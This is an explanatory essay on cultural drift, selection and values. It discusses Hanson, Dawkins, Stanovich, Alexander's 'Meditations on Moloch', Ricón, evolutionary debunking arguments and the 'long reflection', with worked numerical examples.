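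Step 3 is too strong. Fitness is relative, so a lineage can be maladaptive and still grow. Suppose two peoples start equal in number, and one has 2.2 children per couple while the other has 2.6. About 2.1 would keep numbers steady. After ten generations the first people will have grown by 59%, but its share of the total will have fallen from half to about 16%. That outcome may satisfy someone who wants their language or music to survive somewhere, but not someone who wants to shape the future of the whole world.

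The argument is also a reason to survive, not a reason to adopt every adaptive value. A lineage can survive with some maladaptive values if others make up for them. A people who would otherwise have 2.6 children per couple could hold a value that lowers this by 0.4 and still grow. How maladaptive a lineage's values can be before it dies out depends on the competition. In Hanson's race to colonise the galaxy, being 1% slower is enough to lose the best places, but people in rich countries today face nothing so severe.

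Sometimes the maladaptive value is the very thing a person wants to preserve. What matters then is

chance of success = chance the lineage lasts × chance it still has the aim if it lasts

Suppose a pacifist community has a 10% chance of lasting a thousand years and, if it lasts, an 80% chance of still being pacifist. Its chance of doing both is 8%. Taking up arms might raise its chance of lasting to 90%, but if it then had only a 5% chance of being pacifist if it lasted, its chance of doing both would fall to 4.5%.

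The argument doesn't apply to aims that can be achieved without descendants. Someone who comforts a dying friend, for example, achieves their aim that evening. Hanson also expects even the groups that come to dominate the world to drift too. If he is right, adaptive values would extend a lineage's influence but not make it permanent.

Hanson also has a reason for concern that does not depend on caring about one's lineage. He fears that drift will bring "increasing cultural dysfunction" and that better technology may not make up for it. An ageing country with too few workers would be an example. But to support this concern, he needs evidence that maladaptive norms make people's lives worse. Evidence that they reduce the number of descendants is not enough, because a norm can lower fertility and leave most people better off.

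### Rebelling against replicators

The biologist Richard Dawkins ended *The Selfish Gene* (1976) by saying that people, "alone on earth, can rebel against the tyranny of the selfish replicators". A replicator is anything that makes copies of itself, such as a gene. Dawkins extended the idea to culture and coined the word "meme" for a tune, belief or habit that spreads by imitation. He later gave contraception as an everyday example of rebellion. In his view, a couple who use it want something other than reproduction and can act on that, so they have not made a mistake.

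The psychologist Keith Stanovich developed this view in *The Robot's Rebellion* (2004). He argues that what is good for a person's genes can be bad for the person. A worker bee that dies stinging an intruder may help relatives who carry the same genes, but the bee gains nothing. People also have some motives that serve their genes at their own expense, but unlike bees they can notice the conflict and put their own interests first. Stanovich is just as wary of memes, because an idea can spread without doing its believers any good. He would therefore want people to examine modern norms as critically as their instincts, including the maladaptive marks of status that Hanson thinks people copy.

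In blog essays from 2007 onwards, Eliezer Yudkowsky comes closer to accepting evolved values than to rebelling against them. Selection had a single criterion, fitness, but it left people with many separate desires for other things, such as friendship, music, fairness and knowledge. Selection explains why mothers love their children, but a mother does not love her child as a means of copying her genes. On this view, people can keep what they value without also valuing fitness.

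The rebels' own judgement came from selection, but they can still use it to reject what selection favours, just as people can disagree with their parents in the language their parents taught them. Hanson's argument raises a more practical difficulty, because rebels who have few children will need recruits. They may get them from groups that have many. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and essayist, discusses the Quiverfull movement, American Christians who try to have as many children as possible. Some of them calculated that if they began as 2% of the population and had eight children per couple while everyone else had two, they would make up half of it within three generations. But if 80% of their children left, as Alexander reports for very religious families in general, most of the children would join the rest of society, and each generation of the movement would be only 0.8 times as large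 as the last.

### What competition could destroy

Alexander's 2014 essay *Meditations on Moloch* uses Hanson's phrase "dream time" to describe what competition would take away. Moloch, an ancient god associated with child sacrifice, appears in a poem by Allen Ginsberg. Alexander uses the name for situations in which competitors gain an advantage by giving up something they value, and their rivals then have to give it up too. Everyone ends up in roughly the same relative position as before, but without the thing they valued.

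In one of his examples, rats arrive on an island with plenty of food and spend their spare time making art. Their numbers grow until food runs short. Then a sect gives up art to spend more time foraging, and fewer of its young die. Suppose the rats who still make art raise 5% fewer surviving young than the sect does, and the two groups start at equal size. After 100 generations, only about 60 of the island's 10,000 rats will make art. This can happen even if every rat would prefer an island with art.

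Alexander thinks spare resources, physical limits, the need to please customers and voters, and coordination hold this process back for now. He compares the present to a dead whale on the sea floor, where the first animals to arrive can feast until others come and multiply. He fears that technology will remove these restraints, and draws on Bostrom's scenarios of value loss to imagine how that could end. Hanson's 2009 essay treats much modern spending on art and morals as a symptom of maladaptation. Alexander largely accepts this description but thinks art, philosophy and love are what people should protect.

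Alexander also accepts that ignoring selection has a cost. If patriarchy makes a society stronger because women spend their lives bearing children who will work and fight, it can spread whatever it does to women, but a society that ignores all such pressures may collapse or lose to its neighbours. He contrasts an anarchist commune, which is pleasant but fragile, with Sparta, which was strong but miserable. Sparta is an odd choice, because a harsh society is not necessarily adaptive, and Sparta shrank from about 8,000 citizens in 480 BC to, according to Aristotle, fewer than a thousand by the later fourth century. Alexander's solution is a single power strong enough to end such competition, probably a superintelligent machine that shares human values.

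The blogger José Luis Ricón replied in 2015 that Alexander underestimates how well people cooperate. Alexander had described a lake with 1,000 fish farms. Each farm would earn $1,000 a month in clean water, but each farm that pollutes lowers every farm's monthly earnings by $1. If they all pollute, nobody earns anything. A filter costs $300 a month, so if they all use one, each earns $700. But a farmer who then removes the filter earns $999, and the others soon follow. Ricón proposes a contract that takes effect only if every farmer signs it, with a court to fine anyone who breaks it. No farmer can gain by refusing to sign and leaving the others to filter, because the contract would not take effect. If one farmer holds out for a bribe, the court has to decide who had a right to pollute before the contract.

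Ricón argues more generally that people care somewhat about one another, can foresee problems and can change the rules. They can prepare for a meteorite, for example, which selection cannot do. His answer works well for the farmers on a lake, who are all alive, know one another and share a court. It is harder to apply to competition between lineages, because people who have not been born cannot sign a contract, and rival countries may have no court above them. Ricón himself treats minds that can copy themselves and a badly designed superintelligence as unsolved problems, so he and Alexander disagree more about the present than about the distant future.

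*Moloch*, a post by a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, questions whether competition has to destroy everything except the winning trait. The answer depends on whether a competitor can make up for lacking one quality by having more of another. A politician might have ten units of effort, each of which adds two points of appearance or one point of substance. If only the total counts, the politician should put all the effort into appearance. But if different voters demand different qualities, so that the lower score decides the election, the politician should put two-thirds of it into substance. Some human values may be protected in the same way. Children need care for many years, so competition between human families is unlikely to eliminate parental love. Music is more vulnerable, unless it helps people find partners or work together.

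### Could people be happy near subsistence?

Hanson rejects the assumption that a competitive future would be miserable. In his 2009 essay on Overcoming Bias, he says that descendants living near subsistence level will be "basically happy", but he gives no argument there. When a critic later objected to such a future, Hanson replied that the critic seemed to think the typical human life in history had not been worth living. The critic answered that he would rather those lives had been better than more numerous. Hanson also said that adding trillions of ems with worthwhile lives to the humans who would exist anyway sounded good to him.

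The critic could give that answer and still think past lives were worth living, since a worthwhile life can be much worse than another that was possible. The disagreement is partly about how to compare populations of different sizes. Suppose one world has 10 billion people with a welfare of 10 each, and another has a trillion people with a welfare of 1 each. The second world has ten times the total welfare but a tenth of the average. Philosophers use the name "Repugnant Conclusion" for the claim that a huge population with lives barely worth living could be better than a smaller population with much better lives. Some accept it, including Ricón, with reservations.

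Such lives might not be happy. *What do poor people think about poverty?* (Our World in Data, 2017) reports surveys in which people living in poverty do not share the romantic view some others take of it. This counts against assuming that people would be just as happy with very little, but it is not decisive, because poor people today can often see that others are much richer, and the descendants Hanson describes may have redesigned minds. Even so, selection would favour happiness in those minds only where it made them more successful. Fear and dissatisfaction can also make people work, so competition alone does not guarantee that Hanson is right.

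### Does an evolutionary origin discredit a value?

All these writers rely on some values when they judge other values. Evolutionary debunking arguments threaten that reliance because they use a value's origin to challenge people's grounds for holding it. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, a paper on which values AI systems should follow, explain the idea with a thought experiment adapted from the philosopher Richard Joyce. You believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, and then discover that someone gave you a pill that causes this belief. The belief could still be true, but you no longer have a good reason to hold it.

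A rule for updating probabilities makes the point more exactly:

new odds = old odds × (chance of having the belief if it is true / chance of having it if it is false)

Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that people owe more to their own children than to strangers. You also feel strongly that they do, and you assume this feeling is nine times as likely if the claim is true than if it is false. Your confidence rises to 90%. Then you learn that selection would have produced the feeling whether or not the claim is true, because parents who had it raised more children. The feeling is no longer evidence for the claim, so your confidence returns to 50%. You have lost a reason for the belief, but this doesn't show that the belief is false.

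The philosopher Sharon Street made the best-known argument of this kind in 2006. As Dale and Saad summarise it, selection strongly shaped human values, and there is no reason to think that knowing moral truths helped anyone reproduce. It would therefore be a remarkable coincidence if our values matched moral truths that hold regardless of what anyone thinks.

The fact that old values have survived selection is not evidence that they are right, so it is a poor reason to trust them as moral guides. A norm that lasted for centuries probably did not ruin the people who followed it, which is all the argument from vanishing lineages needs. If Hanson is correct that new values come from copying admired people, they are in no better position, because such copying is no more obviously a route to moral truth than having many children.

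Some philosophers think the argument discredits only some values. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer hold that it undermines egoism but not impartial concern for everyone, which selection would not be expected to produce. Others have used it against the desire for retribution, or the belief that humans matter more than other animals. If they are right, a value might even be more credible for departing from what selection favours. But a value that selection did not produce may still have spread for reasons unrelated to whether it is justified. Impartial concern, for example, might have spread because it made people look admirable.

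Such arguments are also hard to limit to the beliefs one wants to reject. Someone might give up the belief that humans matter more than other animals because it grew out of loyalty to one's own group. The same reasoning could count against special concern for friends and family, which Dale and Saad think may well be justified. They consider arguments against all values at once the least plausible, because rejecting such an argument may be more reasonable than giving up so many beliefs.

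Street answers that moral truths depend on people's attitudes, much as the rules of etiquette do. On one simple version, what is right is whatever people would still accept after careful reflection with full information. Beings who had evolved differently would then have different moral truths. This removes the coincidence, but it does not make all existing values correct. Someone who thinks that wasting food is always wrong might drop the belief on such reflection, and on this view they would have been mistaken all along.

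### Drift or moral progress?

Many changes that Hanson might class as drift look to other people like moral progress. One of his readers said most of them were a shift from irrational norms to rational ones. In this reader's view, harsh or superstitious rules once helped societies survive, and prosperity now lets people live without them. Another reader asked why anyone should oppose cultural drift, since the values they used to judge it also came from culture.

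Any culture that drifts will tend to see its history as progress, because it measures the past by its present values. Suppose a norm moves one step in a random direction every decade. It has taken 100 steps in the last thousand years, so a thousand years ago it was typically about 10 steps from where it is now, and 250 years ago it was about 5 steps away. People looking back would see their ancestors gradually approaching the right answer, even though the norm moved at random.

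Agreement with present values is therefore not enough to show that a change was progress. The case is stronger if the change followed from a principle people already held, or from learning something new. The abolition of slavery fits both descriptions well. Many slave owners already claimed to believe that all men were equal, and former slaves gave accounts of their lives that defenders of slavery found hard to answer. A change in skirt length doesn't follow from an earlier principle or a new discovery. Hanson could reply that abolitionists also needed prestige to succeed. That is probably true, but a good argument may need prestigious supporters before people listen to it.

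Progress of this kind could raise fitness, lower it or make no difference. If it lowers fitness, the argument from vanishing lineages applies most strongly to the people who welcome it. Someone who thinks equality between men and women is a moral achievement will want it to last, and so has a reason to look for ways to combine it with families large enough to sustain a population. They have no reason to give up equality, since that is what they want to preserve.

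### Holding change back to decide

People who are unsure what to value still have to act. Dale and Saad discuss several rules for doing so. One is to follow whichever moral theory seems most likely to be true. Another is to weigh each theory by how likely it is and how much is at stake if it is true. Suppose you think there is a 70% chance that animal suffering matters little and a 30% chance that it matters enormously. The first rule lets you largely ignore animal suffering, while the second may not. But the second rule requires comparing the stakes under different theories, and there is no agreed way to do that.

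Another option is the "long reflection" proposed by Toby Ord and William MacAskill, a period, perhaps lasting centuries, in which people who were safe from extinction would work out what kind of future they wanted before doing anything irreversible. The reason to slow change would then be to give people time to examine their values by argument, rather than to give selection time to alter them.

Hanson objects that irreversible change is too common to prevent. Many small choices, by people who influence one another, can add up within a few decades to a change that would be extremely hard to undo. Preventing that for centuries would take a far stronger world government than preventing a nuclear war or a pandemic would. The pause would also alter the values it was supposed to protect, because people might get used to a static world and come to think it ideal. If ending the pause required broad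 agreement, a small group could block it forever.

Some supporters of the idea agree that this sounds grim, but think uncontrolled competition between ems would be worse. One of them said that most of history was very static by modern standards, so people might cope well with less change. Another thought the dispute was really about values, since Hanson does not aim for a future that is good by present standards. Hanson answered that he does have values and that his imagined age of ems probably contains more of what he values than the present world does. He prefers even an unregulated age of ems to a reflection that never ends. A reflection that takes several centuries may also finish too late to matter if ems or very capable AI arrive within a century or two.

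Selection would also continue during the pause unless somebody controlled who had children. Suppose 1% of people belong to a group that doubles every 25 years and whose children all stay in it, while the number of other people stays the same. After 200 years, the group will make up 72% of the population, and its views may determine the outcome of the reflection.

Hanson accepts that people might slow change in a few areas for a limited time, to think about especially important decisions. A twenty-year ban on genetic changes to children's motives, for instance, would require much less power than halting cultural change, and people could let it lapse if they decided it was a mistake.
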